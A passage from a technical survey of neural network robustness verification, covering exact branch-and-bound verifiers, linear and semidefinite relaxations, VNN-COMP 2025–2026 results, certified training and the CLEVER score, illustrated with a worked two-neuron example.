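| First ReLU (x₁ + x₂) | Second ReLU (x₁ − x₂) | Margin | Nearest failure in L∞ |
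|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | none |
| on | off | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1/2, at (1/2, 1/2) |
| off | on | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 1/2, at (1/2, −1/2) |
| on | on | 1 − 2x₁ | 1/2, for example at (1/2, 0) |

Each distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, as for any linear classifier. In the second row the weights are −1 and −1, so their L1 norm is 2, and the boundary is 1/2 away. The boundary point must also belong to the pattern, and it does, because the second ReLU receives exactly 0 at (1/2, 1/2). The exact distance to failure is 1/2.

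An attack can easily miss the nearest failure. If it changes only x₂, the margin is 1 − |x₂| and the first failure it finds is at distance 1, which is a valid upper bound but twice the true distance. A gradient attack that starts exactly at the origin may not move at all, because both ReLUs bend there and common software sets the slope at the bend to zero, which makes the gradient zero.

### Branch and bound

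With 500 undecided neurons there are more than 10^150 patterns, so no computer can check such a table row by row. Branch and bound discards many patterns at a time. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that can be solved quickly. The relaxed problem includes every case possible in the real network and more, so its smallest margin is a lower bound on the true smallest margin. If this bound is positive, the radius is safe. Otherwise, the verifier picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem into one part with the neuron on and another with it off, and bounds each part in the same way.

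In the two-neuron network, take a radius of 0.4. Each ReLU then receives a value between −0.8 and 0.8. The relaxed problem has a smallest margin of −0.2, which proves nothing, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU:

1. With the first ReLU off, the bound is 0.2, so this part is safe.
2. With the first ReLU on, the bound is still −0.2, so the verifier splits on the second.
3. With the first on and the second off, the bound is 0.2.
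4. With both on, the bound is 0.2.

Every part is now proved safe, so the distance to failure is more than 0.4. The proof took five linear programs. At a radius of 0.3, the first linear program gives a bound of 0.1, so no split is needed. At 0.2, interval arithmetic alone is enough. Verification takes more work as the radius approaches the true distance, because the slack in the relaxation must be smaller than the remaining margin.

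Many real images also need no splits, including more than 95% of the test images on the MNIST network with 121 undecided neurons. A few images account for most of the computation. On the network trained on adversarial examples, the median image needed no splits, but one required more than 50,000 linear programs.

Most leading verifiers now replace the linear programs with faster relaxations that run on graphics processors. Each bound may be looser, but the verifier can check far more parts in the same time.

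### Minimizing the distance or testing radii

So far the verifier has answered a yes-or-no question about one radius. The distance itself requires either a different objective or several such questions.

MIPVerify can minimize the distance directly by removing the fixed radius and finding the smallest change that makes the classifier err. For L∞, it adds one variable t that must be at least as large as the absolute change in every pixel value, and minimizes t. For L1, it adds one such variable per pixel value and minimizes their sum. L2 gives a quadratic objective, which needs a more general solver. None of these adds on-off variables. Each relaxed problem gives a lower bound on the distance within its part of the search, and the solver discards any part whose bound is at least as large as the smallest failure distance found so far.

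*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds the same kind of minimization into a verifier called Marabou. Marabou solves a relaxed linear problem and then looks for neurons whose output does not match max(z, 0). It tries to repair the mismatches and splits on a neuron when repair is not enough. The modified version, called MarabouOpt, was the better choice on some problems and MIPVerify on others.

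The alternative is to test one radius after another. In the two-neuron network, suppose an attack has found the failure at distance 1. A test at 1/2 returns a counterexample, and tests at 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16 all return proofs. The distance to the nearest failure therefore lies between 7/16 and 1/2, a gap ratio of 1.14. Further tests each halve this interval without reducing it to a single point, whereas direct minimization returns exactly 1/2.

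Strong and colleagues criticize this kind of search because each test repeats much of the work of the others. Tests at small radii partly make up for this because they have much tighter neuron bounds. A direct minimization needs neuron bounds that hold over a region large enough to contain the nearest failure. If we know only that the two-neuron network has a failure within a distance of 1, each ReLU's input may be anywhere from −2 to 2. The first relaxed problem then gives only the trivial lower bound of 0 on the distance, and the solver must go through all four patterns.

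Testing radii also works with any verifier, so Bosman, Berger and colleagues chose it in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They searched a grid of 200 L∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for MNIST images on 12 networks. Their method runs several tests at once. A proof at one radius makes any running test at a smaller radius unnecessary, and a counterexample does the same for larger radii. Running two tests at a time, with an average of 12 tests per image, cut the average time per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours but raised total processor time from 2.8 to 3.5 hours.

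### What a time-out leaves behind

Some tests would run for days, so every verifier needs a time limit. A time-out gives no information about the radius tested, but proofs and counterexamples at other radii remain valid. Suppose a verifier proves that 0.003 is safe, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample within 0.009. The distance to the nearest failure then lies between 0.003 and 0.009, a gap ratio of 3. If the counterexample is only 0.0084 from the image, the upper end is 0.0084. If an attack has found an even closer failure, the upper end is the distance to that failure.

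Bosman and colleagues limited each test to one hour. Tests timed out or broke down in other ways, such as running out of memory, inside the final bracket for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs. For the rest, the bracket was a single grid step of 0.002. One step can still be a large relative error for a fragile image, since a bracket from 0.001 to 0.003 also has a gap ratio of 3. The networks in these pairs were small and had ordinary training, and time-outs were more common on the larger networks they tested.

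A direct minimization that runs out of time also gives a bracket. The lower end is the smallest lower bound among the parts the solver has not finished, and the upper end is the distance to the nearest failure it has found. The lower end can stay at zero for a long time, and in the two-neuron network it is still zero after three linear programs.

Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a moderately narrow bracket for every network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest L1 change within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. Like the other hardness results, this one applies only to the worst case.

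### What complete verifiers can handle now

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run every tool on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a requirement on the output and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026.

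The winner of VNN-COMP 2026 was alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast relaxations on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

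The 94% is not a good guide to image classifiers. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of those. Its results on some of the other problems vary much more:

| Networks | Time limit per problem | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
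| CIFAR-10 vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters, radius 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Convolutional networks trained for provable robustness, radii 1/255 to 8/255 | 360 s on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign networks with two-valued weights, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, radii of 1 to 15 grey levels | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
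| VGG-16 on ImageNet, 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, which involves more complicated functions than ReLUs.)

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel or a few, which leaves most neurons fixed. Verification has improved on the aircraft networks, where runs originally took from seconds to days and some never finished.

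Rewriting a network can make a proof harder to find without changing the distance to failure. One set of problems in the competition includes networks that a program has rewritten to compute the same outputs with more undecided neurons. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 120 problems in this set, while the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 94.

The shares in the table do not apply to randomly chosen images, because the organizers want problems that separate good tools from weak ones. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the proposers removed images that a simple relaxation could verify. For the networks trained for provable robustness, they deliberately included many slow cases. Alpha-beta-CROWN had timed out on only 5% of the problems for those same networks when it was run on all test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Finding a distance also takes more than one test per image.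 At Bosman and colleagues' average of 12 tests, a limit of 100 seconds per test means up to 20 minutes for each image.

### Sparse changes

Most of this work concerns L∞. Verification against sparse changes, which alter a few pixels by any amount, has its own difficulty because the verifier must consider which pixels change, and a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) improved the state of the art for this problem. The paper measures a change by the number of pixels altered, so a colour pixel counts once even if all three of its values change.

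Their method uses branch and bound but splits on the positions of the changed pixels instead of the states of the neurons. For each pixel, a linear relaxation gives the most that changing it could lower the bound on the margin. The worst case for k changes is then the sum of the k largest effects. Suppose the bound starts at 10 and four pixels could lower it by 6, 5, 1 and 1. Changing the first two could bring it down to −1, so the first test is inconclusive. Every other pair leaves a bound of at least 3, so the verifier can concentrate on that one pair.

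Millions of pairs or larger sets remain, so the method checks them in groups. For example, it can cover every pair from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 by examining the three sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, since each pair appears in at least one of them. The verifier samples some groups at the start to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest. If a set cannot be split further and the relaxation still fails, the verifier uses a mixed-integer solver.

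Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For changes of up to five pixels, the method verified 87% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 86% on convolutional ones, taking an average of 75 and 151 seconds respectively. The best earlier verifier verified 43% and 61%. Because the number of changed pixels is a whole number, yes-or-no tests can determine exactly how many pixels must change to cause an error. If no change of up to five pixels causes an error but some change of six does, the distance to failure is six.

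### When a verified radius is wrong

A proof is much harder to check than a counterexample, because it may depend on thousands of subproblems and on the software that solved them. An error in any of these can make the "verified" radius larger than the true distance to failure.

One cause is rounding. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Suppose someone replaces the constant 1 in the two-neuron network with the first expression. The network is unchanged in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic will correctly prove that a radius of 0.4 is safe. But the program that runs the network computes a margin of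 0 at the origin, which is an error inside the verified ball. Running the program at the origin would reveal this error, but a designer could make the rounding matter only elsewhere in the ball.

The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. Solvers treat an inequality as satisfied when the violation is tiny, which can produce false counterexamples. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is real. If rounding makes a solver rule out a part of the ball that contains a failure, the resulting proof is false, and no equally simple check will detect the error.

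Rounding also caused problems with the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a radius safe while another received credit for a counterexample just outside it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organizers compute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output meets the failure condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs this close to the boundary, the verdict may still depend on how the network is run.

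A second cause is that the deployed model differs from the verified one. Rounding the weights to eight bits creates a new network with its own distances to failure. Preprocessing can also change how large an image change a verified radius covers. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before the network receives them, a radius of 1/255 at the network's input covers changes of only a quarter of a grey level in the image.

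Bugs in the verifier are a third cause, and ordinary test problems may not reveal them. In the 2026 competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. ACT received full points because no tool produced a counterexample. But the proposers had already removed almost all images for which a strong attack found a failure, and they warn that the problems may therefore not expose false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems. The competition provides little evidence about whether its 77 additional proofs are correct.

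The penalties are hard to interpret because the published totals combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN received one penalty and Agate received 955, many of which Agate's developer attributes to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. SobolBox reports some problems as safe after sampling inputs and optimizing from the most promising ones. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they do not establish verified radii.

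Problems with known answers provide a better test. One set in the competition encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks. Four tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100 without a penalty. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains failures that the alpha-beta-CROWN team hid from standard attacks. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 of these failures, while a simple tool that relies on PGD to find counterexamples found none.

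Some safeguards apply to individual proofs. PyRAT can account for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. ACT checks whether neuron values on sampled inputs fall within its computed bounds, and a value outside them reveals a bug. Users can run a strong attack inside the verified ball, where one success refutes the proof. They can also require the margin to stay above a small positive number instead of zero. In the two-neuron network, requiring a margin above 0.0001 lowers the largest radius a verifier can prove from just under 0.5 to just under 0.49995, but the proof then tolerates output errors of up to 0.0001.

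The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to write its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. If a bug in the verifier made the proof wrong, the checker would reject it, instead of a false radius being reported. Several research groups are working on such proofs, and the competition's organizers hope to require them eventually.

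## Lower bounds from relaxed verification

An incomplete verifier skips the search through neuron states and uses a relaxation alone. It replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce within a radius with a larger set with a simpler shape. As in branch and bound, a positive margin everywhere in the larger set proves the radius safe, and otherwise the verifier returns "unknown".

A relaxation can only make the verified radius smaller. Both sets grow with the radius, and the larger one reaches the failure boundary first. How much radius this costs depends on which relations between neurons the simpler shape leaves out. The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to show this exactly. Its margin is

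m(x) = 1 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

and its L∞ distance to failure from the origin is 1/2.

### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation computes a separate range for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ wⱼyⱼ + b, and each yⱼ lies between αⱼ and βⱼ. The smallest possible z, called l, uses αⱼ where wⱼ is positive and βⱼ where it is negative. The largest, u, uses the opposite endpoints. The ReLU output then lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), and the next layer's ranges are computed from these output ranges.

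In the two-neuron network at radius ε, each ReLU receives a value between −2ε and 2ε and outputs a value between 0 and 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 4ε, which proves every radius below 1/4 safe. The true limit is 1/2. The bound is loose because it treats the two outputs as independent, although both depend on the same x₂. The first ReLU outputs 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), so they cannot both reach 2ε for the same input.

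### The triangle relaxation

For l < 0 < u, the graph of a ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. The smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), described by

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin. Branch and bound starts from the same linear program. Unlike intervals, the program keeps the linear relations between the neurons' inputs.

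With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the third constraint becomes y ≤ z/2 + ε. Summing this constraint over both neurons gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε, because x₂ cancels. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3ε, so every radius below 1/3 is proven safe.

The remaining shortfall is visible at the corner (ε, ε), where the first ReLU outputs 2ε and the second receives 0, so it outputs 0. But the triangle allows the second ReLU to output up to ε, since an input that was 2ε half the time and −2ε the other half would average 0 and give an average output of ε. No such averaging is possible here, because the first ReLU's input equals 2ε only at this corner, where the second's input is 0. The triangles don't capture this constraint because they treat each neuron separately.

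### Backward linear bounds

Linear programs are slow on large networks, so faster methods use a single straight line on each side of the ReLU:

s · z ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any slope s from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. Dhillon and Daniel, with six co-authors, introduced a method called Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It sets s to u/(u − l), so the two lines are parallel. The bound on the margin then comes from working backwards through the network:

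1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Write each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the pixel values remain.

The result is a linear function a·x′ + c that never exceeds the margin in the ball around x. Its minimum over the ball is a·x + c − ε‖a‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, as in the formula for linear classifiers. The same procedure, applied layer by layer, gives the bounds l and u for each neuron, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

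*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) allowed the two lines to have different slopes. Its method, CROWN, can set the lower line's slope s for each neuron to keep that line close to the ReLU. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is s·l²/2 on the negative side and (1 − s)u²/2 on the positive side. The total is smallest at s = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and at s = 0 if u is smaller. CROWN's verified radii were up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and it took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

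Choosing the line with the smallest area is only a rule of thumb. With l = −1 and u = 3, the rule picks s = 1. If the worst image for the whole network gives z = −1, this line allows an output of −1, whereas s = 0 would give the correct value of 0. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports that tighter lines sometimes lead to looser final bounds. Some newer verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN, therefore adjust the slopes for each image by taking gradient steps on the final bound.

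In the two-neuron network, both ReLUs have negative weights in the margin, so only their upper lines affect the bound. Fast-Lin and CROWN both give m ≥ 1 − x₁ − 2ε, so they give the same radius as the triangle, 1/3. They can give a looser bound than the triangle when a ReLU has a positive weight, because its lower bound then matters and a single line cannot match both pieces of the ReLU.

On a real network, l and u change with ε in a complicated way, so there is no formula for the largest radius that can be verified. As with a complete verifier, one finds it by testing a series of radii. The usual search doubles the radius after a proof and halves it after an "unknown", then bisects. Bisecting an interval of length 0.3 down to 0.00001 takes 15 tests.

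### Semidefinite relaxation

The ReLU y = max(z, 0) is also the only solution of

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0

since the last condition means that y is either 0 or z. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built a relaxation on this form. They put the number 1, the pixel values and the neuron outputs in one list v and consider the table P = vvᵀ of all pairwise products. Every condition on the network is linear in the entries of P. The only difficult requirement is that P comes from a single list of numbers. They drop it and require only that P is positive semidefinite, which makes the problem convex.

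A positive semidefinite table can also contain the average products of random numbers. The relaxed problem therefore requires y² = yz to hold only on average. For one neuron this gives

y ≤ (z + √((l + u)z − lu)) / 2

which can be looser than the triangle. With l = −1, u = 3 and z = 0, it allows an output of up to 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the triangle.

The advantage appears with several neurons, because the products link them. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the same two ReLUs as in the network above. The squares of the two ReLU inputs add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4ε², so the inputs cannot both be large. This limits y₁ + y₂ to (1 + √2)ε and raises the verified radius to √2 − 1, about 0.41, which is still below 1/2. In the relaxation's worst case, x₁ is ε and x₂ is ε or −ε with equal probability. Each real ReLU would then output ε on average, but the averaged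 condition allows 1.21ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius ε | Radii proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | below 0.25 |
| Triangle, Fast-Lin and CROWN | 1 − 3ε | below 0.33 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1 − 2.41ε | below 0.41 |
| Exact verification | 1 − 2ε | below 0.5 |

For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the advantage over the linear program grows with the square root of the dimension. They also obtained useful guarantees at an L∞ radius of 0.1 for an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, whereas earlier relaxations gave them only up to about 0.05. But the table P has a row for every pixel value and every neuron, so even a network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons needs more than 800,000 distinct entries.

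### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers based on linear bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that choosing better lines would not close most of the gap between these verifiers' lower bounds and the upper bounds from attacks.

Salman and colleagues considered every method that replaces each layer's nonlinear functions with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. This family includes Fast-Lin, CROWN and several verifiers that had seemed unrelated. Some of these solve the dual problem, which maximizes a lower bound on the margin instead of minimizing the margin over the relaxed set. The paper proved that, under mild conditions, both problems give the same best bound. For ReLU networks, no method in the family can give a better bound than the triangle relaxation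 does when it uses the tightest neuron bounds it can compute itself. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of each ReLU by itself, but not of the network as a whole.

They computed this optimum to find out how good it is. This required solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to find l and u, and then one for each rival class. They estimate that a single machine would take about 11 days to do this for ten images and a network with 10,000 neurons. They ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

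The table shows some of their results on MNIST, each a mean L∞ radius over ten images. The fast bounds come from a method closely related to Fast-Lin, and the attack distance comes from PGD runs at different radii.

| Network | Training | Fast linear bounds | Best layer-by-layer relaxation | Attack distance | Attack distance ÷ best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional layers | ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
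| 2 convolutional layers | adversarial examples | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 1.8 |
| 2 convolutional layers | provable robustness | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
| 4 convolutional layers | ordinary | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 4.9 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 neurons | ordinary | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 2.7 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 neurons | adversarial examples | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 | 4.5 |

For all the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the verified radii. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. In the table's five rows for networks without provable training, the best relaxation closed only 7% to 15% of the gap between the fast bounds and the attack distance.

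Ten images per network is a small sample, and part of the gap may come from the PGD attack missing closer failures. But another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the relaxation. It tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples, at a radius of 0.1. The best relaxation verified 38% of the test images, while a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit verified 66%. At least 27% of the images were therefore safe at this radius, but no method in the family could verify them.

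Salman and colleagues point to three causes of looseness in relaxed verification. The bounds l and u describe each neuron separately, as if the neurons in a layer could reach their extremes in any combination. Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in later layers. Each undecided neuron adds its own slack, because its triangle contains points off the ReLU's graph.

### Getting past the barrier

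The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately, so a joint constraint on several neurons can overcome it. In the two-neuron network, y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + ε holds for every input in the ball, while the triangles gave only y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε. Adding the tighter constraint limits y₁ + y₂ to 2ε and proves every radius below 1/2 safe, which matches the network's exact safe range. Tang lists such multi-neuron relaxations among the proposals for closing the gap.

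Another option is to relax a ReLU together with the linear layer before it. The triangle relates y₁ only to the sum x₁ + x₂, but y₁ ≤ ε + x₂ and y₂ ≤ ε − x₂ also hold everywhere in the ball. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε, which again gives the exact radius. A neuron with many inputs has far too many such constraints to include them all. Verifiers can instead solve the relaxed problem, find a constraint that its worst point violates, add it and solve again. These constraints are called cutting planes because each cuts off part of the relaxed set that contains no real outputs.

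Semidefinite relaxations are also outside the family, and researchers have recently combined them with faster methods. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes SDP-CROWN, which adds second-order constraints to CROWN's linear bounds, and a semidefinite method that generates cutting planes as it runs. The paper's own method tries a fast verifier before a slower one, which is sound because an image needs only one valid proof. On an MNIST network, a semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. Running a linear relaxation first raised the total to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. At most 48% of the images could be robust at that radius. The linear relaxation certified additional images despite being looser because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge and the network had been trained with a different relaxation from either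 verifier's.

The shape of the allowed changes can matter as much as the relaxation of the ReLUs. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, studied changes confined to a few blocks of an image. Exact treatment requires a yes-or-no variable for each block. They replaced these variables with a limit on the sum of the blocks' L2 changes. Compared with exact treatment, this increased the computed worst case by only 0.34% on average and took less than 3% of the time. On a network trained on adversarial examples, the method verified 91% of the images, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. The result is for a fixed patch budget, so it does not give a distance in L1, L2 or L∞.

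Branching also gets past the barrier, because a neuron that a branch fixes as on or off no longer needs a triangle. β-CROWN includes these on-off conditions in the backward linear bounds, so it can process each branch almost as quickly as CROWN processes the whole problem. There can still be too many branches to process. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on seven-layer convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples. In each of five settings, it verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Networks of this kind remain hard to verify, but ten images are too few to show that the share of images it can verify is close to zero, since a verifier that succeeds on 26% of images would fail on all ten about one time in 20.

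### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can have the same distance to failure but differ greatly in how much a relaxation can prove. Like the two-neuron network, a network with margin 1 − max(2x₁, 0) has a distance to failure of 1/2 from the origin. For this network, even interval propagation, the crudest method, proves the exact radius, because it gives a margin of at least 1 − 2ε. The bound is exact because the network has no hidden cancellation.

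Certified training steers a network towards weights of this kind. For each training image, it computes interval bounds at a chosen radius and finds the lowest margin they allow against each rival class. It then applies the usual cross-entropy loss to these worst-case margins. The loss falls only if the bounds improve, so training reduces the slack in the bounds as well as the network's real sensitivity. Training on adversarial examples affects only the sensitivity, since its loss depends on the failures an attack finds.

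Training with intervals usually gives better results than training with a tighter relaxation. Melis and colleagues cite other researchers' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. Recent methods combine a small interval term with a loss on adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues' version, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples. It then trains a student with the same architecture, using the interval loss plus a term that matches the student's probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's probabilities on the unchanged images.

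The next table compares teachers and students. The true robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy (a lower bound) and the accuracy under attack by AutoAttack (an upper bound).

| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | 0 of 10 images |
| MNIST, 0.3 | student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
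| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | 0 of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | 0 of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | 0 of 10 images |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, attack and verification disagree on less than 1% of the images. However, the student's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's on unchanged images and 5 points lower under attack, so it is less robust as measured by the attack. Its verified radii are larger mainly because the network is easier to analyse, rather than because failures are farther away. On MNIST, the student loses little accuracy on unchanged images and does slightly better than its teacher under attack.

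The small example suggests why training for provable robustness lowers accuracy. The margin 1 − max(2x₁, 0) is easy to bound because it ignores x₂, but the classifier may need x₂ for other images. The error rate rises quickly with the training radius. Salman and colleagues trained small MNIST networks for provable robustness and found that the networks misclassified 4% of unchanged test images after training at a radius of 0.1, 39% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.4.

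The trade-off has improved over time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training on interval bounds alone gives 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% verified accuracy, both about ten points below AD-CERT's. The weight of the interval term controls the balance. When Melis and colleagues lowered this weight on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

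### CLEVER: an estimate without a guarantee

One widely used score looks like a verified radius but is not one. It is based on a valid lower bound. Let L be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within a radius R of the image. A change δ within this radius can lower the margin m(x) by at most L‖δ‖, so the distance to failure is at least the smaller of m(x)/L and R. With several rival classes, the bound is the smallest of the values computed for each.

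In the two-neuron network, the gradient is (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−2, 0), depending on which ReLUs are on. Its largest L1 norm is 2, so L = 2, which gives the exact distance of 1/2. On a large network, finding L exactly again requires searching through the on-off patterns. Fast-Lip, a companion method to Fast-Lin, instead bounds each entry of the gradient separately. In the two-neuron network, the entries can reach 2 and 1 in absolute value, though never at the same point, so Fast-Lip uses L = 3 and proves a radius of 1/3. Overestimating L makes the radius smaller but keeps it valid.

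CLEVER estimates L from random samples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) computed gradients at 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the largest norm from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many bounded random values often follows a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fitted this distribution to the 500 maxima and used its upper end as the estimate of L.

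If this estimate is too low, the score is too high and may exceed the true distance. The fitted distribution passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images, but that shows only that it matches the samples. Suppose the margin falls steeply only in the region where 20 particular pixel values are all in the upper half of their allowed ranges. A random point in an L∞ ball lands in this region about once in a million draws, so there is a 61% chance that all 512,000 samples miss it. A curve fitted to those samples could not reveal the region, even though the nearest failure might be there.

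Any score above an attack distance is such an error, and these errors occur in practice. For the ImageNet network Inception-v3, Weng and colleagues found L2 scores above the Carlini-Wagner attack distance on up to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, usually by a small amount. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. On an MNIST network with capped ReLU outputs, even the mean score exceeded the mean attack distance (3.31 against 2.35) when the attack targeted the least likely class. These counts include only the errors that the attack exposed.

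A CLEVER score cannot serve as the lower end of a bracket. It can still help compare large networks that no verifier can handle, and a score far below the attack distance may be a reason to try a stronger attack.

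## Lower bounds for large networks that are built or altered to be certifiable

On ordinary networks large enough for ImageNet, general verifiers usually run out of time or prove very little, apart from special cases such as changes to a few pixels. Two approaches give verified radii at that scale, but only by changing the classifier. One builds a network whose scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. The other classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. In both cases the radius is a lower bound on the new classifier's distance to failure, and nearly all the results are in L2.

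### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if a change of size ‖δ‖ in its input never changes its output by more than L‖δ‖. Suppose a classifier's list of scores has this property in L2. If the list moves by a distance s, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most √2·s, which happens when one falls by s/√2 and the other rises by as much. No error is possible while √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin m(x), so

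r₂(x) ≥ m(x) / (√2·L)

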